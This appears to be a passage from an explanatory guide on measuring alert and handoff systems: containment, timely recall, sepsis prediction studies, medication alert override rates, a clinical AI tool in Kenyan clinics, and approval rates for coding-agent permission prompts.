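| Needed a person, never got one | 50 | 150 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 82% |
| Precision | 83% | 83% |
| Recall | 83% | 50% |

The number of customers who needed a person and never got one has tripled, while containment, which also counts customers who give up and close the window, has risen by 12 percentage points. Precision has not changed, so staff would notice only that fewer conversations reach them. Recall has fallen, but the company can't calculate it without reviewing conversations that stayed with the chatbot.

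Speed can be equally misleading. At Alibaba, the chats that no human took over earned poor ratings but were 64.6% shorter than comparable chats with human workers. Judged only by containment and duration, they would have looked like the best part of the service. The problem was visible only in the ratings, and customers rated just 17% of the chats in the study.

A containment target can also discourage workers from stepping in early, because each takeover lowers the containment rate. At Alibaba, ratings fell less when workers stepped in before the algorithm raised a flag than when they stepped in after it flagged a frustrated customer. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the customers, but a company that penalised early takeovers would risk delaying some of them.

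Companies can audit a random sample of the conversations that the chatbot handled without staff. They can also send a small random share of eligible customers straight to staff and compare their ratings and repeat contacts with those of customers who start with the chatbot. The comparison should include everyone who started with the chatbot, even if staff later took over. Otherwise, a change in the handoff rule would also change which customers the company is comparing.

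## Measuring whether a warning comes in time

Recall gives full credit for a flag that arrives too late to help. If an agent managing a company's servers warns an engineer that a disk is filling up, recall counts the problem as caught whether the engineer has an hour to clear space or ten seconds. To measure timeliness, evaluators also need to know when the problem first became detectable, how long people took to respond, and when it became too late to act.

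### Where the time goes

Suppose the disk starts to fill unusually fast at 14:00 and is full at 15:00, when the company begins to lose orders. Five things have to fit between the first detectable sign and the last useful moment:

- Detection delay runs from the first sign to the flag. The agent takes 25 minutes to conclude that something is wrong.
- Waiting time is how long the flag sits in a queue, here 5 minutes. It lengthens when operators are busy.
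- Noticing takes 4 minutes, because the engineer is working on something else.
- Diagnosis takes 12 minutes, while the engineer finds out which program is writing the data.
- Action takes 9 minutes, to stop the program and free some space.

The total is 55 minutes, so the engineer finishes with five minutes to spare. The flag's lead time is 35 minutes, and the response (everything after the flag) takes 30. A flag is in time if its lead time is at least as long as the response.

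Saving a minute helps equally at any stage, so a shorter queue can help as much as a better model. Teams should record each stage separately and look at the slow cases as well as the average. The later stages can be slow. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), clinicians using TREWS, a system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, entered an evaluation of 53% of its alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. If every alert had come an hour before the last moment when action could help, nearly half would have had no recorded evaluation by then, though some clinicians may have acted before entering one.

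### Timely recall

Timely recall is the share of cases that needed a person and that the system flagged with enough time left to act. If ten such cases arise, the system flags eight, and a response takes 30 minutes, timely recall is the number of those eight flagged with at least 30 minutes left, divided by ten.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
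| Lead time in minutes | 120 | 75 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 12 | 5 | no flag | no flag |
| In time? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Recall is 80%, but timely recall is 50%. Timely recall would rise to 60% if the team could respond in 15 minutes and fall to 20% if it needed an hour. The model is the same in all three cases, so a vendor can't quote a single figure for timely recall without knowing how fast the customer's staff respond. The vendor can instead publish timely recall for a range of response times, so that each customer can find the figure for its own staff.

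Many evaluations instead report the median lead time, which is 40 minutes here. This is longer than the 30-minute response, but it leaves out the two events that the system missed. The median can also rise without giving any operator more time. For example, it would rise to 50 minutes if the system stopped raising its three late flags.

### Scoring patients instead of hours

The most evidence on timing comes from sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Sepsis kills 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020). Treatment has no sharp deadline, but studies of septic shock, the most severe form, link each hour of delay to a 3.6–9.9% increase in mortality.

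Prediction models recalculate a patient's risk every hour or every 15 minutes, and testing them by marking each prediction right or wrong can be badly misleading. Suppose two patients develop sepsis, and a flag counts as correct in any of the six hours beforehand. One model flags the first patient in all six hours and never flags the second, so it misses a patient but has an hourly recall of 50%. Another model flags each patient once, six hours ahead. It warns staff about both patients, but its hourly recall is only 17%.

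Hourly scoring also makes false alarms look rare, and counting an agent's errors by action instead of by session has the same effect. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (2022) tested a model on 17,441 hospital stays, which averaged about 137 hours. If false alarms occurred at random in 1% of hours, about three-quarters of patients would have at least one during a stay of that length.

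Event-based scoring avoids both problems by following a few rules:

1. Each case of sepsis counts once, however long it lasts.
2. The system gets credit if it raised at least one flag within a set period before onset.
3. Repeated flags about the same patient within a few hours count as one.
4. Flags outside that period count as unnecessary, and evaluators report them per patient or per day.

The period in which an alert counts needs an earliest limit as well as a latest one. Scored by stay, the ward model flagged 388 of the 557 patients who developed sepsis, a recall of 70%. But only 182 of the 388 developed sepsis within 24 hours of their first alert, and 97 developed it more than three days after. Those 97 alerts may have been little more than lucky guesses about very sick people. If only first alerts in the 24 hours before sepsis counted, recall would be 33%.

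Scoring by patient can still make a model look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same data by patient and by prediction. They tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital software company Epic, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Doctors never saw the model's alerts. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

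The AUROC was 0.86 when scored by patient, with six false alerts for each true one, and 0.62 when scored by prediction, with 24. For patients with sepsis, the patient-level method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The prediction-level figures are closer to what a nurse answering every alert would experience, while the patient-level figures are more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch.

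### Rewarding early predictions

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, an international competition, used a score that depended on when a warning came. Teams wrote software that predicted sepsis or no sepsis for every hour of a patient's stay in intensive care. For patients who developed sepsis, a positive prediction earned points from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after, with the most at 6 hours before. Positive predictions more than 12 hours early lost a little. A negative prediction lost nothing until 6 hours before onset, and then lost more with each hour. For patients who never developed sepsis, each positive prediction lost a little and each negative one scored zero.

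The organisers' published scoring code gives 1 point for the best-timed prediction and deducts 0.05 for a false one and 2 for no prediction 3 hours after onset. Points change linearly between these values, so one can calculate a patient's total for different patterns of predictions.

| Predictions for a patient with sepsis | Total points |
|---|---|
| Positive from 12 hours before onset onwards | 7.5 |
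| Positive from 6 hours before | 5.0 |
| Positive from 3 hours before | 1.7 |
| Positive from onset | −2.7 |
| Positive once, 6 hours before, then negative | −9.0 |
| Never positive | −10.0 |

In the first four rows, the score rewards earlier warnings, as intended. The fifth shows that it still adds up hours rather than events. A single flag at the ideal moment could save the patient's life, but it earns only one point more than no flag at all. The score therefore suits a risk display that staff check every hour better than an alert that has to reach them once.

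Reyna and colleagues rescaled the totals so that perfect predictions score 1 and never warning scores 0. The best teams scored about 0.4 on data from two hospital systems that had supplied training data, according to *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* (2023). On those two systems, teams with a high AUROC usually scored high too. At a third hospital system, whose data the teams had never seen, the correlation between AUROC and score was only 0.05, so a model's ability to rank patients gave almost no indication of whether its predictions were well timed.

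### Whether the alert comes before the doctor's suspicion

Even a flag raised hours before onset is useless if the doctor has already started treatment. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders blood tests and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record, which the model uses as input, and its risk score jumps at 10:15. At 14:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator would record a lead time of nearly four hours, even though the doctor suspected the infection and ordered treatment before the score rose.

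The first version of the Epic model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted, used antibiotic orders as an input. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of them, or 18%, yet missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. Of the patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

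Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested directly whether the model relied on signs of treatment. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they evaluated its predictions three times, discarding more of the later ones each time. They defined the start of treatment as the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

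| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, patients the model flagged were no more likely to have sepsis than patients overall, 4.9% of whom had it. Some of the drop occurs because records contain less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell further. The evaluation is also strict, because a doctor can order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. When only antibiotics and fluids counted as treatment, the Epic model's AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor.

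*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) examined 2,253 visits to two county emergency departments in which the patient had sepsis and the model raised an alert. Half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. They set the threshold at each site so that recall was 60%, then measured how long before sepsis onset the first alert came. The medians and quartiles of these times can be used to estimate timely recall.

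| Health system | Lead time that 45% of sepsis cases got | Lead time that 30% got | Lead time that 15% got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 2.7 hours | 7.3 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Oregon | 1.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 81.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.7 hours | 1.9 hours | 6.6 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.9 hours | 4.2 hours | 27.4 hours |

If staff needed about two hours, timely recall at Emory would be about 30%, half the headline recall. These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before the blood count required by the model was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to 42%.

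The new version did much better when compared with the doctors. When Wong and colleagues used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. Oregon's result was weaker than its median of 3.4 hours suggests, because in a quarter of the cases caught there, the alert came essentially no earlier than the doctor's order.

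These results are good evidence that the second version does more than copy doctors' suspicions, but they can't show how often it finds patients doctors would have overlooked. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody recognised could not count as a case. The alerts were also live, and some may have prompted the orders that Wong and colleagues used to date the doctors' suspicion.

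The choice of onset time may make all these models' warnings look timelier than they are. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before onset as defined by the standard criteria. By that measure, an alert two hours before onset is five hours late, and fewer than 15% of the sepsis cases at Emory got a timely alert.

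### Whether treatment came sooner

The most direct test of an early warning is whether patients get treatment earlier and do better. In a prospective study of TREWS published in 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, which excluded alerts that followed treatment. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. In a companion study, prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner.

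TREWS had flagged every patient in that comparison, so the study measures the benefit of responding quickly, not the benefit of having the system. The study also did not assign response times at random. Doctors probably confirm an alert fastest when the signs are clear, and a ward with time to answer alerts may also give better care in other ways. The adjustment can correct for these differences only if the records capture them.

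A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of a smaller effect. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviews a trial at one centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The comparison covers every stage from detection to action, so slow responses and ignored alerts both reduce the measured benefit.

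### When an agent's question comes too late

An agent's questions also need to come in time, because it may have to redo each step it takes on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks with some necessary information removed and supplied it partway through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask for the information, so its skill at noticing gaps did not affect the results.

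The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model typically needed with full instructions. For comparison, agents also did each task either with full instructions or with no message. They made three attempts per condition, over 6,000 runs in total, and a test counted as a success if at least one attempt succeeded.

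Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits to a course of action. If *C* is the share of the agent's steps so far that depend on the missing information, the answer can keep at most (1 − *C*) of its initial value. Almost every step depends on the goal, so *C* rises quickly when the goal is unclear. Fewer steps depend on any one input, and the agent may find the right data by searching.

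| Task and missing information | Tests | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 18 | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 28 | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 21 | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 24 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
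| Code repair, constraint | 31 | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Office work, goal | 65 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |

The tool-use tasks, which take 6 to 20 steps, fit the prediction best. Learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. Receiving missing inputs lost its value more gradually, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that it stays useful until about halfway.

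These samples are small. The 78% for goals is 14 successes in 18 tests, and several of those tests are the same task given to different models. For inputs, the benefit at the halfway point is about one extra success in 28. According to the paper's summary, an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but in the code-repair tasks even an answer 90% of the way through raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points. In the office tasks, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made no measurable difference. The safest conclusion is that early answers are better and the deadline depends heavily on the kind of task.

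Delay also wasted work. In the office tasks, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the steps taken before the message when it came at 10%, but 22% of them when it came at 90%. The agent may still have learned something useful from some of those steps.

In a separate test, three models, all now out of date, did 100 office tasks each and could ask a simulated user for missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although it was told that information might be missing. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task was missing information, so 52% may well be too little. They also describe the models' questions as late, but their standard for lateness comes mostly from the tool-use tasks, because the office tasks showed no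 clear best time to ask.

*HiL-Bench* found that some gaps in a goal only become apparent once an agent has started work, so the agent can't always ask about them in its first few steps. A fairer measure of when questions are asked would start when the agent first had evidence of the gap and end at the first step that depended on the answer and was hard to undo.

### Seconds to take the wheel

Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request, for example when lane markings disappear. Here the lead time is called the time budget, the seconds between the request and the point where the car reaches the hazard or its limits. Researchers measure takeover time, from the request until the driver brakes or steers, and takeover quality, which includes how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to a collision.

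A fast takeover can still be a poor one. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. When Eriksson and Stanton let drivers take over with no emergency, the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a phone or another device, and they responded sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for many drivers in the conditions where takeovers are slowest. Weaver and DeLucia also examined takeover quality in a 2022 meta-analysis and found that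 short time budgets and distracting tasks both made takeovers worse.

People work faster when they have less time, but they do the job less well. A company that assumed its operators need only as much time as their fastest responses took would overstate timely recall. It should use the time in which most operators respond well.

### Earlier or more certain

A system can usually flag sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then raise more unnecessary flags. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the opposite choice at a hospital using TREWS, whose designers made it wait for a sign of organ failure before alerting because clinicians asked for this. Becker's Hospital Review reports a similar trade-off in a comparison of Epic's model with simpler checklists. The model was more accurate when it was most confident, but it missed more cases and gave later warnings.

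Ordinary recall hides much of the cost of waiting. In an invented example, a team tries four thresholds on the same 50 past incidents.

| Risk at which the system flags | False flags a day | Recall | Flagged at least 30 minutes ahead | Flagged at least 2 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 66% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 6 | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| 40% | 15 | 88% | 70% | 36% |
| 20% | 40 | 96% | 84% | 60% |

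Raising the threshold from 40% to 60% removes nine false flags a day and lowers recall by 8 percentage points. Timely recall for a 30-minute response falls more, by 20 points, because the system also takes longer to flag many of the incidents it still catches.

The team can plot timely recall against false flags, with one curve for each response time, to see the whole trade-off. Below, S marks a short response time of 30 minutes and L marks a long one of two hours.

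```
                    Share of incidents flagged in time
False flags a day   0%        20%       40%       60%       80%
               2      L       S
               6            L                S
              15                      L                S
              40                                  L           S
```

Fawcett and Provost proposed a related plot in 1999, with the false-alarm rate on one axis and the time to detection on the other. Plotting timely recall instead has the advantage that missed cases automatically count as failures.

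The S curve flattens towards the bottom. Going from 15 to 40 false flags a day raises timely recall by 14 percentage points for a team that responds in 30 minutes, and by 24 points for a team that needs two hours. The slower team might do better to shorten its response time. At 15 false flags a day, cutting it from two hours to 30 minutes would raise timely recall from 36% to 70%.

The plot should include any rule that silences repeat flags, because an early false alarm can block a later, better-timed flag. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the Epic model for eight hours after each alert, its prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an alert too early, so the model was muted during the hours when a warning would have been most useful.

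## What override and approval rates show

A timely flag helps only if the operator acts on it. Hospitals usually measure this with the override rate, the share of flags that operators dismiss or act against. The equivalent for a coding agent's permission prompts is the approval rate, since approving a prompt means dismissing a concern. Both rates are ambiguous. An override rate of 90% could mean that operators are rightly dismissing poor flags or that they are ignoring good ones.

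### Four outcomes of a flag

To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge the flags as well as count the responses.

| | Operator followed the flag | Operator overrode the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted flag | Appropriate acceptance | Inappropriate override |
| Unnecessary flag | Inappropriate acceptance | Appropriate override |

An override is appropriate if the dismissed flag did not merit attention and inappropriate if it did, in which case the harm it warned of may occur. Inappropriate acceptance means following an unnecessary flag, as when a doctor withholds a needed drug because of an alert that didn't apply. The override rate combines appropriate and inappropriate overrides.

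In an invented example, two hospital systems each raise 1,000 flags a month, and doctors override 900 of them in both hospitals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted, followed | 90 | 90 |
| Unnecessary, followed | 10 | 10 |
| Warranted, overridden | 10 | 510 |
| Unnecessary, overridden | 890 | 390 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were inappropriate | 1% | 57% |
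| Share of warranted flags overridden | 10% | 85% |

If overriding a warranted flag leads to an injury one time in ten, about one patient a month is harmed under System A and 51 under System B. System A should raise fewer flags, since its doctors already tell warranted flags from unwarranted ones. In System B most flags are warranted, so the hospital needs to find out why doctors dismiss them. Someone has to review a sample of overridden flags to distinguish the two cases, because the followed flags look identical in both hospitals.

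Medical studies that assess overrides usually report the share that were appropriate, but this figure can make a bad system look good. If System B raised 10,000 more unnecessary flags and doctors dismissed them all, the share of overrides judged inappropriate would fall from 57% to 5%, even though just as many patients would be harmed. The share of warranted flags that doctors overrode would stay at 85%, so it is the better main figure.

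The table is based on the assumption that following a warranted flag is always right. But a doctor may read a warranted alert about two drugs that interact, prescribe both anyway, and order blood tests to monitor the patient. This is recorded as an override even though the care was good. Reviewers therefore need to judge the response separately from the alert, as Park and colleagues did for 382 alerts in Seoul. They judged 340 overrides appropriate and 15 inappropriate, so 96% were appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant, and doctors inappropriately overrode 15 of those, or 54%. With so few relevant alerts, the true share could plausibly be from about 34% to 72%.

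### What reviews of medication alerts found

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, and the type of alert made a large difference. For allergy alerts, at least 63% of overrides were appropriate in every study where they were judged. For drug interaction alerts, the share ranged from 0% in one study to more than 80% in others.

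One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues (2014), compared several types of alert for outpatients. The last column below shows each type's override rate multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers found inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
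| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but inappropriate overrides were about eleven times as common for kidney alerts. If a hospital switched off its most overridden alerts first, it would switch off the kidney alerts before the allergy alerts, even though doctors were wrongly dismissing far more of the kidney alerts.

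Even these judgments may be generous, because reviewers often accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", and Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors did monitor the patient. Still, inappropriate overrides seem to be linked to more harm. In an intensive-care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight could explain some of that gap, if reviewers judged an override more harshly when they saw that the patient had suffered.

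Newer reviews have not narrowed the range much. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies reviewed examined patient outcomes. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 earlier systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. The paper suggests that hospitals track the share of appropriate responses against a baseline, which would be far more informative than the override rate.

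### What moves the override rate

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed 102,887 alerts over 18 months in a Seoul emergency department. Doctors overrode 63.8% of them. The alerts appeared as a line of text beside the order and did not interrupt the doctor's work. Several factors predicted overriding:

- Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64% of their alerts, compared with 56% for senior faculty.
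- Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill.
- The rate was 86% for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting.
- Doctors overrode 52% of allergy alerts, 65% of dose alerts and 73% of alerts about how to give the drug.

The differences by seniority and severity remained after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the other factors. The most experienced doctors overrode least, which is surprising because one might expect them to need alerts least. Yoo and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so senior doctors may have been better at recognising good alerts or may have accepted more bad ones. The severity pattern is unclear for the same reason, since doctors may take more care with very sick patients or may get more relevant alerts about them.

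How a hospital detects overrides can matter more than any of these factors. Park and colleagues, working at the same hospital, found that many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again. The computer log counted these alerts as followed, but Park and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the same prescription reappeared within 48 hours. By that measure, at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed in their sample were overrides. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the correction would probably be smaller elsewhere, but an override rate taken only from logs is likely to be too low.

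Logs can also make doctors look more dismissive than they are. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. Some may have picked the quickest option on the menu. A follow-up could test this by counting how many patients had another blood pressure reading within, for example, a month.

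The design of an alert also affects how doctors respond. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, so design does not explain the whole gap. But comparing override rates between two hospitals makes little sense if only one lets doctors scroll past an alert.

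### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Language models can comment on almost any part of a patient's care, so it is harder to define what counts as following an alert. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one offered optional advice. A red mark warned of a serious problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

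The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the rest, the tool ran without showing them its output, so Korom and colleagues could see what it would have flagged.

Clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, so acknowledgment did not show that they had acted on it. Penda instead tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final check of at least one part was still red. If a clinician changed a prescription in response to an alert, the model checked the new version and usually cleared the red if the change had fixed the problem. A remaining red could mean that the clinician had not seen the alert, had not read it or had disagreed with it.

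This measure improves on an ordinary override rate because the silent group shows how many visits would end in red if nobody saw the alerts. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

Penda's engineers cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds after finding that many alerts came too slowly to be useful. Then, from March 2025, respected colleagues coached clinicians on using the tool, and managers told each clinician how their left-in-red rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

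Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In three of the four areas they judged, the benefit was larger after the active rollout.

| Area of care | Fewer errors with the tool, first month | Fewer errors with the tool, after active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
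| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The coaching probably helped, but everyone with the tool got it at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the faster software, improved prompts and practice.

The left-in-red rate seems to track treatment errors. The doctors found them in 68% of visits where treatment ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. For tests, the colours bore no relation to the error rate, so there would have been little reason to press clinicians to clear those reds. Ranking clinicians on the measure also gives them a reason to write whatever clears the reds. Their notes did get longer, though fuller notes may also be better. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

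Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at Penda, this time without extra incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23.2% if only cases where clinicians followed none of the advice count as overrides, and 80.5% if cases where they followed part of it also count.

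The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28% of cases, so it must have faulted at least half of the partial responses. An analyst who counted those as acceptances would have missed much of the problem. But safe advice isn't always worth an interruption. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, who finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though rarely wrong. Njeri also says the tool caught a possible heart defect in a baby who would otherwise have gone home.

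The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, which affected about 2% of patients in both groups. A co-author told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The tool may therefore still have a modest benefit, but better responses to alerts have not yet measurably improved patients' health.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

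Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex. At least two other explanations are possible, and all three could be partly true.

There is some direct evidence that people approve requests out of habit. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all. In a test by Anthropic, most of the paid testers approved clearly dangerous commands that the company had planted among the permission requests.

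The second explanation is that nearly all the requests are safe. Suppose users ought to refuse one request in 200. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than someone who approved every request without reading it. The actual rate of 97% is lower than both, which suggests that users refuse some requests for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different approach.

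A third possibility is that users have to make different kinds of judgments about plans and commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user is the best judge of whether that is what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products let users attach comments or changes when they review a plan. Users may often reject a plan to improve it, rather than because they see a danger.

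Commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and linked 31 of them to approval prompts that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run, so even an attentive user may be unable to spot the danger.

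Safe requests probably explain most of the 97%, since an agent that asks before every command will ask about many harmless ones. Habit and unclear prompts might explain why people also approve dangerous commands. An experiment could distinguish between these two causes by showing half the users a plain description of each command's effects. If those users refused many more of the planted commands, poor wording would be a large part of the problem.

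The approval rate also excludes actions that users approved in advance. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. If users exempted more of their routine commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier on average. The approval rate might then fall, which could look like greater vigilance even if users were reading prompts less carefully.

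A team cannot assume that developers who check an agent's code carefully also check its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the two habits separately and know little about how they are related.

### Compliance and reliance

Override and approval rates cover only what people do when a flag appears. Joachim Meyer, a researcher on human responses to warnings, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system raises a flag, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. For example, a nurse shows reliance by skipping a round because the monitor is quiet. False alarms tend to weaken compliance, and missed problems tend to weaken reliance, so a single score for "trust in the system" can hide opposite changes in the two.

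Compliance is the share of flags that operators act on, and evaluators should calculate it separately for warranted and unnecessary flags. If a system has 15% precision and operators act on every flag, 85% of those actions are unnecessary. Evaluators also need to know how often people would have acted without the flag, which Penda could estimate from its silent group.

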